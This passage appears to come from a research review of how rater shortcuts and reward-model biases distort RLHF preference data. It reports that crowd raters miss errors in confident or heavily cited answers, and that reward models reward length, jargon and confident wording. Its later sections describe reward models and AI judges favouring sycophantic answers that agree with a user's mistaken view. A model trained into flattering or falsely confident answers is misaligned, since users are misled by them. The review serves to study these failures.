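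The small weight on false statements could mean that people don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. Agreement among the workers who marked errors supports the second explanation. It was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for false statements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. False statements are harder to spot than refusals because a wrong date looks like a right one. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p per pair, at a rate of over £13 an hour. They therefore typically spent less than three minutes looking for ten types of error in two answers. If they missed many false statements, the regression was based on unreliable marks, which alone would shrink the estimated weight. The study therefore can't show exactly how much people would care about errors they knew of.

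Workers' general impression of an answer also affected how they marked specific faults. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Workers scored it below the answer it was paired with more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it more often as false and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request.

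In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers as before, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found false statements.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
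| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked false statements at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, about a fifth of it in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. Assertive tone was a misleading cue here, since the assertive answers had the most false statements and the workers marked the fewest in them.

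The exact figures are uncertain because the sample of 300 includes only about 60 answers per style, and the researchers say that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests in this style, compared with 3.5% ordinarily. But their length can't explain why crowd workers marked *more* errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

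Another group rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68, which is strong for human judgements of text. This doesn't show that assertiveness causes high scores. People may hear a good answer as assertive because it is clear and complete, or a model that knows a subject may write about it both confidently and well. The hidden instructions come closer to a causal test because the researchers chose the style. Cautious answers received the lowest scores, while assertive ones scored only slightly above ordinary ones. But the instructions also changed the content, so isolating the effect of tone would require pairs of answers that make identical claims in different tones.

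Looking for errors may also change what people reward. In the same study, the workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these matched the marked errors more closely than did the scores from workers who gave only an overall opinion. Hosking and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist influenced the scores. This is plausible, but the same people supplied both the marks and the scores, and a wish to be consistent would have had a similar effect.

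### Citations

Unlike most cues, a citation also makes checking easier because it tells the rater where to look, so it might encourage scrutiny. People seem to want citations most where mistakes could do harm. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked participants which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. Participants chose the medical sentence 57% to 76% of the time, depending on which of the other seven categories it was paired with.

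People may use the citations, or they may just like to see them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 12,000 votes from a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. The team added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, so each coefficient shows how much a feature shifts the log-odds of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21, so answers with more citations tended to win.

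For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI model read the cited pages and judge whether each one supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers were otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation, on the paper's normalized scale, would give an answer about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

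Many of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot, because some pages were on a related topic and some claims differed only subtly from what the page said. A visitor would have had to open the page and compare it with the answer. The near-equal coefficients are what we would expect if few visitors checked, although the researchers stress that their analysis is correlational. Thoroughness could also account for part of the result, since answers that make more claims have room for more citations of both kinds.

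Researchers judging scientific answers showed a different pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between AI-written answers and could open the sources. When one answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 percentage points. When its lead in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, the chance rose by 1.8 points. Diversity measures how evenly the citations are spread over different sources, so citing eight papers once each is far more diverse than citing one paper eight times.

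The two studies may have found different results partly because experts with access to the sources are less easily misled by padding, but the studies also differ in other important ways.

First, Hou and colleagues and *Search Arena* measured slightly different things. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations with the diversity of sources held fixed, so their negative result is largely about citing the same papers repeatedly. Adding a new source usually increases both the number of citations and their diversity. Hou and colleagues' estimates imply that an answer that led by one standard deviation in both would lose a little under two points. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for the number of citations combines any benefit of variety with any harm from clutter.

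Another difference is that both answers in a SciArena pair drew on the same retrieved papers, whereas the systems in *Search Arena* did their own searching. A longer list of sources in *Search Arena* could therefore be a sign of a better search. Appearance may matter too, because SciArena's citations put authors' names and years in the middle of sentences, sometimes four in a row, which makes a heavily cited answer tiring to read.

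Neither design can show that adding a citation to an answer would change a vote, because nobody added or removed citations at random. The analyses also don't report who opened a source. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the researchers preferred citations that supported the claims, so we can't say whether the researchers told good citations from bad ones. In a second dataset, of only 169 comparisons, people with doctoral-level training did penalize answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a fault that a reader can spot without opening any of the papers.

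Two randomized experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, although they measured trust rather than preference. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Adding references increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and did so about as much when the references were invented or the links were broken. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the page, but evidently not enough to expose the bad references.

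Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%, even though hovering takes a second or two.

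Some participants in this experiment received random citations taken from other people's questions, and they trusted the answers less than participants with valid citations did. This conflicts with Li and Aral's result, perhaps because random citations take less effort to check than invented ones. A random web address looks wrong as soon as it appears, while an invented reference can look fine until somebody tries to find it. Valid and random citations looked identical until someone hovered over them, so the lost trust probably came from the minority who hovered, including any doubts they carried over to later answers. People who hovered also reported less trust in general, but they may have hovered because they were already suspicious.

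### Length, formatting and expertise

In *Search Arena*, length predicted votes more strongly than the number of citations did. Its coefficient was 0.33, which means about a 58% chance of winning for a one-unit lead in length. The coefficient was only 0.16 for questions that asked for a simple fact. Visitors seem to have wanted longer answers mainly where there was more to say, which would make their preference for length partly a preference for content. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, scores also rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

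Raters do not always prefer longer answers. Hou and colleagues found no clear effect of length among SciArena's researchers; longer answers did slightly worse, but chance could explain the difference. In their smaller dataset, a lead of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 21 percentage points. Both groups of raters were highly trained and judged scientific answers, so expertise alone does not prevent a preference for length. That preference may not be a mistake, because the smaller dataset compared only two models, and the one that wrote more may also have written better.

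The evidence on formatting is weaker. The organizers of the French government's chatbot comparison site warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully, and may favour ones that are longer, more confident or full of emojis. They present no measurements of this. Miroyan and colleagues also compared a model with web search to the same model without it. On tasks such as rewriting text, voters tended to prefer the version without search, which often used headings and lists. The researchers suspect that presentation played a part, but the preference was small enough to be due to chance.

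Some findings suggest that background affects how people use cues. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology, though having a degree doesn't mean knowing the topic. *Search Arena* compared experts with visitors more directly. Three experts judged 100 of the visitors' pairs and agreed with the visitors 68% of the time when neither side called a tie, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. The other 32% weren't necessarily visitors' mistakes, because only the visitor knew what the question was for.

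### Time and access to sources

The most direct way to test whether raters rely on cues instead of checking would be to vary how much time they have, or whether they can open the sources, and see if their preferences change. Few experiments on preference ratings seem to have done this. Most of the existing evidence is about how long people happened to take, and it is mixed.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who caught a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people judged whether claims were true, time and accuracy were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10). Participants in that experiment saw passages retrieved from sources, an AI's explanation, both, or neither. Among those who saw only an explanation, people who took longer were *less* accurate (correlation −0.54).

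These results need not conflict. People choose how long to spend on each item, and they tend to spend longer on the ones they find hard and are likely to get wrong anyway. This can hide a real benefit of extra time.

A quick rating does not prove that the rater skipped something. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes, but individual annotators' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. One fast annotator was a professional reader with a degree in English, and excluding this person's ratings changed the overall result about as much as excluding those of much slower annotators. The stories contained nothing to look up, so a fast reader could do the whole job quickly. A fast reader would save only a small part of the time needed to check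 a cited research report.

A better experiment would give similar raters the same pairs of answers, randomly assign each rater a time limit of perhaps two or thirty minutes, and let only half of each group open the sources. If raters with thirty minutes and access to the sources favoured long, confident answers as often as the other raters did, we would have to treat that preference as a matter of taste. If they favoured such answers less often, we would conclude that the other raters had been using length and confidence as a substitute for checking.

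## What a reward model can infer from partly checked comparisons

Quick comparisons cost little, so a developer whose raters check only part of what they read can collect more of them. This corrects some kinds of mistakes, but not all, by letting other raters outvote one who is wrong.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose careful raters would pick output A over output B 93% of the time, but in 40% of comparisons the rater is distracted and clicks at random. Raters then pick A 0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 76% of the time. The gap between the outputs' Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.6 to 1.1 and takes more labels to estimate, but A still scores higher.

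Missed errors are different. Suppose A is correct and plain, while B is polished and contains one error. A rater who notices the error picks A. A rater who misses it picks B with probability s, because B looks better. If raters notice the error with detection probability d, then

P(A) = d + (1 − d)(1 − s) = ds + 1 − s

With s = 0.7, the results are:

| Detection probability d | Share of raters who pick A | Score gap in favour of A |
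|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 44% | −0.2 |

The wrong answer gets the higher score whenever d is below (s − 0.5)/s, which is about 0.29 here. If polish is more persuasive, more raters have to notice the error. The threshold rises to 0.44 when s = 0.9, and if everyone who misses the error picks B, at least half of the raters have to notice it.

More labels don't help when d is below the threshold. With d = 0.2, a majority of 101 raters would still pick A by luck about 11% of the time. With 1,001 raters, the chance is less than one in ten thousand. Developers rarely show one pair to so many people, but a reward model is trained on many pairs in which a polished answer hides an error, and it learns the average result.

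In the earlier example of a five-minute check on a summary, d was 60% for a one-page source and 10% for a novel. If s is 70%, a correct but plainer summary would win 72% of comparisons when the source is one page and 37% when it is a novel.

A few careful raters may not be enough to fix this, because P(A) depends on the average d. If a tenth of raters catch 90% of errors and the rest catch 20%, the average d is 0.27 and the wrong answer still wins narrowly.

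*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction about a different source of error, the stress that annotation work may put on raters. Independent errors centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if raters work independently. In one example, a fifth of the labels come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, a score gap of 0.12. The gap is tiny for one pair, but it recurs across every similar pair, and policy training can amplify it. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no direct evidence that stress shifts preference labels.

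Raters who share working conditions may also make the same mistakes at the same time. This doesn't change the average shift, but it makes a dataset less informative than the same number of independent ratings would be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

Correcting for noise doesn't necessarily help either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that many methods for noisy labels assume uniform error rates, whereas raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose a developer assumes that raters reverse their true choice 10% of the time and corrects for it. If A won 44% of the votes in a pair, the correction would change that to 42.5%, which is slightly further from the truth. Such a correction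 moves every result away from 50%, so it can't reverse a wrong majority.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts both kinds of error into one formula. The log-odds that a rater picks the first output over the second are

η + βΔ

Δ is the first output's quality minus the second's, according to the considered judgement R\*. The attention multiplier β sets how strongly Δ affects the choice, and at β = 0 Δ has no effect. The default leaning η covers everything that pushes the rater towards one output regardless of Δ, such as its position on the screen, its format or a striking phrase. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

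Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the effort of checking against its value. In the theory's standard version, β is one divided by the cost of information, so a difference that takes twice as much effort to examine has half the influence on the choice.

The polished answer fits this description. If nobody notices its error, the log-odds of picking A are −0.85, which reflects only the default leaning. Raising d to 0.2 adds 0.6, so the log-odds are still negative at −0.25, but raising d to 0.5 adds 1.5, which brings them to 0.65 and makes A the winner.

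Now suppose two pairs have no default leaning. In the first, the outputs are almost equally good (Δ = 0.2) and raters see the difference clearly (β = 1). In the second, one output is far better (Δ = 4), but the difference lies in details that few raters check (β = 0.05). The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, so raters pick the better output 55% of the time. Xing describes the first pair as hard because the outputs are close in quality, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives both pairs the same score gap of 0.2.

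When two outputs are close in quality, a reward model does little harm by treating the difference between them as trivial, since either output would be fine. But it also treats a difference as trivial when raters missed it, and that difference may be exactly the sort of mistake that developers most want to train away.

This also makes it harder to choose which pairs to label. Liu and colleagues describe methods that save money by asking raters about the most informative comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, developers learn little from a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain, so these methods tend to avoid lopsided pairs. But a pair may also be near 50–50 because raters can't see the difference. If β is zero and there is no default leaning, each label is a coin flip that carries no information about quality, however carefully developers choose the pairs.

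### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Unequal attention can damage the scores even when most raters get every comparison right. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. There are no default leanings, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference Δ | Attention β | Log-odds for the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε |
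| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

In each comparison, most raters favour the better output, but B's advantage over C is much easier to see than A's advantage over either. Scores can reproduce these log-odds exactly only if the gaps between them add up. If A is ahead of B by ε and B is ahead of C by 5ε, A should be ahead of C by 6ε, but the raters' choices put it ahead by only ε. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so training produces scores that fit them approximately.

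If the three pairs appear equally often and C's score is set to zero, the best fit for small ε satisfies

2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε

The solution is r(A) = 8/3 ε and r(B) = 10/3 ε. The reward model ranks B first, although A is better and most raters said so. A win that was easy to see raises B's reward a lot, while the model treats A's two narrow wins as evidence that A is only slightly better than the others.

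The reversal also occurs when the differences are larger. With ε = 0.4, raters prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Solving exactly for the scores gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that B will beat A 53% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. In the small-ε case, A returns to first place if the pair of A and B appears more than twice as often as each other pair, even though the outputs and raters are the same.

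If β is the same for every pair, none of this happens, because the scores are simply the true qualities multiplied by β.

### Why choices alone can't settle it

A better formula might seem to be the answer. Since we know that choices depend on η, β and Δ, we could try to estimate all three. However, the choices reveal only the total, η + βΔ. Suppose raters pick the first output 60% of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.4. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

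| Explanation | η | β | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters looked closely, and the first output is slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Raters barely looked, and the first output is much better | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Raters checked nothing, and the first output looks nicer | 0.4 | 0 | any value |
| Raters looked closely, and the first output is worse but looks much nicer | 1.4 | 1 | −1 |

Xing proves in general that for any quality scores and attention multipliers, some set of default leanings reproduces the data exactly. More labels would let us estimate the 60% more precisely, but they wouldn't help us choose between the rows of the table. A larger reward model wouldn't help by itself either. If we could rule out default leanings, the majority would show which output is better, but not by how much. The three-output example shows that not knowing the size of the difference can be enough to make a ranking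 wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already proved a broader version for human behaviour. They showed that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable account of how the person pursues them. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because "this person wants X and pursues it sensibly" is about as simple as "this person wants the opposite of X and acts against that goal". To choose between them, we have to assume something about how people decide.

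The choice of assumption can matter even with unlimited data. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one if people prefer the stretch with better decisions, but may not be enough if they prefer the stretch that collected more reward.

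### Less attention, many more labels

Even when inattention doesn't mislead, it increases the number of labels needed. Suppose there is no default leaning and the better output wins 60% of the time. Halving β halves the log-odds from 0.4 to 0.2, so the better output wins only 55% of the time and its lead over an even split drops from ten points to five. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes about four times as many labels to be equally sure which output is better.

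Xing proves a minimum number of labels that applies to any method of analysis. Keeping the chance of naming the wrong output to 5% takes at least 21 labels when the log-odds are 0.4, and 82 when they are 0.2. The minimum rises to about 8,100 at 0.02, where raters are barely better than chance, and at zero no number of labels is enough.

This makes slower comparisons look better. If giving raters twice as long doubled β, the developer would need a quarter as many labels and half as many hours of rating. Whether doubling the time would double β has to be tested, and the answer surely depends on the task.

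### Looking for cycles in real votes

Attention can't be measured from choices alone, so Xing looked for one of its possible side effects. If attention varies between pairs, the score gaps should fail to add up, as they did for A, B and C. Xing tested this on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), treating each language model as an item. The dataset had 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of connected models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

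The analysis splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total variation. Noise in the vote counts produces some cyclic variation even when a Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. To measure how much, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from such a model, and the cyclic share averaged 2.5%. It reached 4.2% in very few of them (p = 0.008).

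So a single score per model doesn't fully describe these votes. Xing adds that this does not show that limited attention is the cause. The votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling can also produce cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, notes that cycles also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Even voters who read every word might prefer one model to a second for its accuracy, the second to a third for its style, and the third to the first for its brevity.

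The breakdown by subject is ambiguous. The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1% against an expected 4.5%), where checking takes effort, but there was too little data to rule out chance. There was no excess for mathematics, which fits the attention explanation only if voters found the mathematical answers easy to judge. The overall result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

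The effect is also small. After allowing for noise, describing the votes with a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, while a vote can carry up to one bit. But the cyclic share can be low even when raters aren't checking. If every rater favours polished answers to the same degree, the gaps add up exactly and the cyclic share is zero. The scores then combine quality with a bonus for polish, and this test can't separate the two.

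### What response times could add

Since choices alone are not enough, developers could also record how raters make them. Response time is the obvious candidate because annotation software can log it automatically.

Psychologists often describe quick choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A big difference gets there quickly, while a small one takes longer. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which, with the threshold set to one,

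score gap = average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Their method estimated rewards more accurately than choices alone did, in tests with synthetic data and comparisons of images.

Xing found supporting evidence in an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The researchers who ran it knew how much closer one bar was than the other each time. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this difference (0.0001 bits), but the response time carried some (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference also shifted the log-odds of a choice six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive.

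Unlike the bars, a false claim in a long answer isn't visible at a glance. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that if people know how hard a problem is and stop when more thought isn't worth the effort, they decide quickly on both very easy and very hard problems and take longest on those in between. The 2026 version adds that response time rises steadily with difficulty if people use a fixed stopping rule. Raters who skip checks that take too long, as the previous section described, are closer to the first case, so a fast choice could mean that the answer was obvious or that the rater gave up.

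Looking at raters' response times and choices together would help somewhat. If raters are quick and nearly unanimous, the difference was probably obvious. If they are quick and evenly split, they may have given up, and the developer could send that pair to someone with more time. But raters would also agree quickly if they all fell for the same polished but wrong answer. A method that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would then increase the wrong answer's lead.

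Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove in *Time will tell* that response times can reveal which option people prefer without assumptions about the noise in their choices, provided the times meet a certain condition. However, this method recovers the preferences people act on, and those may rest on things they never checked.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to treat faster choices as stronger preferences, comparing times only within the same rater because some people are always quicker. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard reward model. It didn't help with real times from 227 crowd workers comparing text, the only test here on real text. The researchers suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as writing down their reasons, obscured the signal. Reading time is another likely problem, since a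 long answer takes longer to read however easy the choice is.

Using agreement among four raters worked better than using time, adding 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. But agreement has the same weakness as speed, because raters who miss the same error agree with each other.

Gonçalves proposes measuring this differently, by paying people an extra cent for choosing a particular option and counting how many switch. In Gonçalves's model, more people switch when the problem is hard. This could identify pairs that raters are unsure about, but people would also switch readily between two equally good outputs. The switching rate alone would therefore not distinguish pairs that are close in quality from pairs whose differences are hard to see.

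A more direct approach is to give similar raters short or long time limits, as suggested earlier. If the extra time raises β in Xing's formula and doesn't change the default leaning, any change in the log-odds must come from the real difference in quality. In the polished-answer example, A's share would rise from 44% to 65% as d went from 0.2 to 0.5. This rise is a sign that A is better, even though A got less than half the votes at d = 0.2.

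### What the results assume

The detection example assumes that raters who notice the error always reject B, and that nobody imagines an error in A. Real raters sometimes imagine errors, as the crowd workers who checked hotel descriptions did. False alarms about A, the plain answer, would lower its share further, so raters would have to detect more real errors to make up for them.

According to Xing, the formula η + βΔ is motivated by rational inattention but is derived from it only in one special case. The formula also allows a separate default leaning for every pair, so almost any explanation fits. Developers can narrow the range of explanations by assuming that leanings come from a few measurable features, such as length, and subtracting their effect. They then face the earlier question of how much of a preference for length is really a preference for content.

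Another assumption is that each output's score is unrelated to the others. A real reward model is a language model that scores outputs by their content. It might learn from easily checked pairs that raters reject false claims, and then mark down a false claim that raters missed elsewhere, if it can recognize the claim as false. It might equally learn that raters prefer polished outputs. Both lessons may fit the raters' choices, so researchers have to test the reward model on outputs of known quality to find out which one it has learned.

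## Biases measured in reward models

Researchers can look for shortcuts in a reward model by changing one feature of an answer and measuring how the score changes, by checking which features correlate with high scores, or by testing pairs in which the wrong answer looks better. Each method can miss shortcuts, and the methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same model.

### How to measure a bias

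The method closest to an experiment is to change one feature of an answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, which cancels out changes caused by rewriting alone. Three people also judged each pair.

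Rewriting an answer can still change more than the attribute being tested. In the paper's example of added length, the rewrite replaces "reduces stress" with a claim about cortisol and adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. A reward model could therefore score the longer version higher for its detail rather than its length.

Regression can measure a reward model's biases using ordinary answers, without rewriting them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label 160,800 pairs of conversations for 19 features, such as helpfulness and eloquence. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score, holding the prompt and the other features constant. But if eloquent answers are also better in some way that isn't among the 19 features, the estimate for eloquence will include the effect of that difference.

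The last method uses answers that researchers know to be right or wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts, both written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings. In "easy" pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style; in "normal" pairs, the styles match; and in "hard" pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of pair.

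The highest-scoring reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was correct on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. On hard pairs, its accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A good score on hard pairs can be misleading too. SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers also tested as a scorer, got 69.4% of hard pairs right but only 57.5% of easy ones, so it probably had a bias towards plain answers. Test pairs can also contain cues their makers missed. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the older benchmark RewardBench, the preferred answer to a mathematics problem often has its result in a box, while the rejected answer gives it after the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore choose the preferred answer just by detecting the box.

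### Facts against style

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested several scorers on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the wrong answers contain factual errors. The first three scorers in the table are trained reward models, and the other two are language models prompted to act as judges.

| Scorer | Accuracy when styles match | Accuracy when the wrong answer looks better |
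|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.7% | 35.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5% | 25.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7% | 50.1% |

These reward models often scored the true answer above the false one, but style affected their scores more than correctness did. In one example from *RM-Bench*, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

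Newer reward models do far better on this test. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor of the 2024 leader. The overall score averages the easy, normal and hard scores, so the model's hard score must be at least 78.4%, which is what it would be if the model got every easy and normal pair right.

Reward models still judge factual accuracy less reliably than relevance. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues had reward models pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The same Skywork V2 model scored 98.4% when the bad answers were off topic and 84.6% when they contained factual errors. It did worst, at 66.3%, on exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A program can check whether an answer follows that instruction instantly, so an output that takes little effort to check can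 still be hard for a reward model to score.

The 84.6% figure may also make the model look better than it is. Malik and colleagues counted an answer as accurate or inaccurate only if two language models independently agreed. They spot-checked the results, but answers marked accurate could still contain errors that language models tend to miss.

Reward models are also only moderately good at judging style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests them on diverse preferences, using pairs of answers that differ in style but not in correctness. The best of 24 models chose the intended answer 70% of the time. This suggests that a general bias towards elaborate answers doesn't help much when people want different styles.

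### Results for particular cues

Length was the first of these biases to get much attention. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets, and later researchers often cite their work for the same pattern in learned rewards. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs.

Some recent reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer and a correct one, both under 200 words on average, then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. After padding, an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose the correct answer much more often, while several newer ones chose it less often. The developers of these newer models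 had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to give longer answers higher scores across RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.27). A researcher who saw only this correlation would have concluded that the model shared the older models' bias toward length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people largely shared this preference, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may lose less often in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. That would fit with annotators skipping checks, but the study did not test this explanation.

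To test how confident wording affects scores, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without this hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores gives a model little reward for expressing doubt, even when its answer is wrong.

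Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user, using only questions that a reward model could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses more samples, comparing the average scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average on a substantial share of prompts that contained a misconception.

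Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did. AI judges favoured them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human comparisons with AI ones may therefore make this bias worse.

### Where the biases come from

A reward model's bias may come from the comparisons it was trained on, from the way it learns, or from the language model it started as, so a biased score doesn't prove that raters took shortcuts.

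Some of the bias is already in the preference comparisons used to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data for four of their reward models. When only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, traced bias to individual labels. Their method estimates how much each training comparison raises the reward model's error on a small, carefully chosen test set, for example one in which the better answers are short. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 comparisons flagged in a public Anthropic dataset to be mislabelled. Because the method picked out the worst cases, this share is not an estimate of the error rate across the whole dataset.

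It is less clear whether reward models exaggerate the preferences in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues think they do. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. But a reward model's choice shows only which response scored higher, not by how much. If a reward model learned the 54.4% win rate for jargon exactly, it would score the jargon version 0.18 higher in a pair that differs only in jargon. It would then choose that version every time, even though it hadn't exaggerated the preference. A fairer test would compare the size of the score gap with the log-odds in the training data.

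The starting language model affects how often a reward model favours a user's wrong answer. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested went through the same Skywork training process but began as different language models. The one built on Qwen3-8B favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, compared with 31% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The sets of questions differed slightly because each included only those that the reward model could answer.

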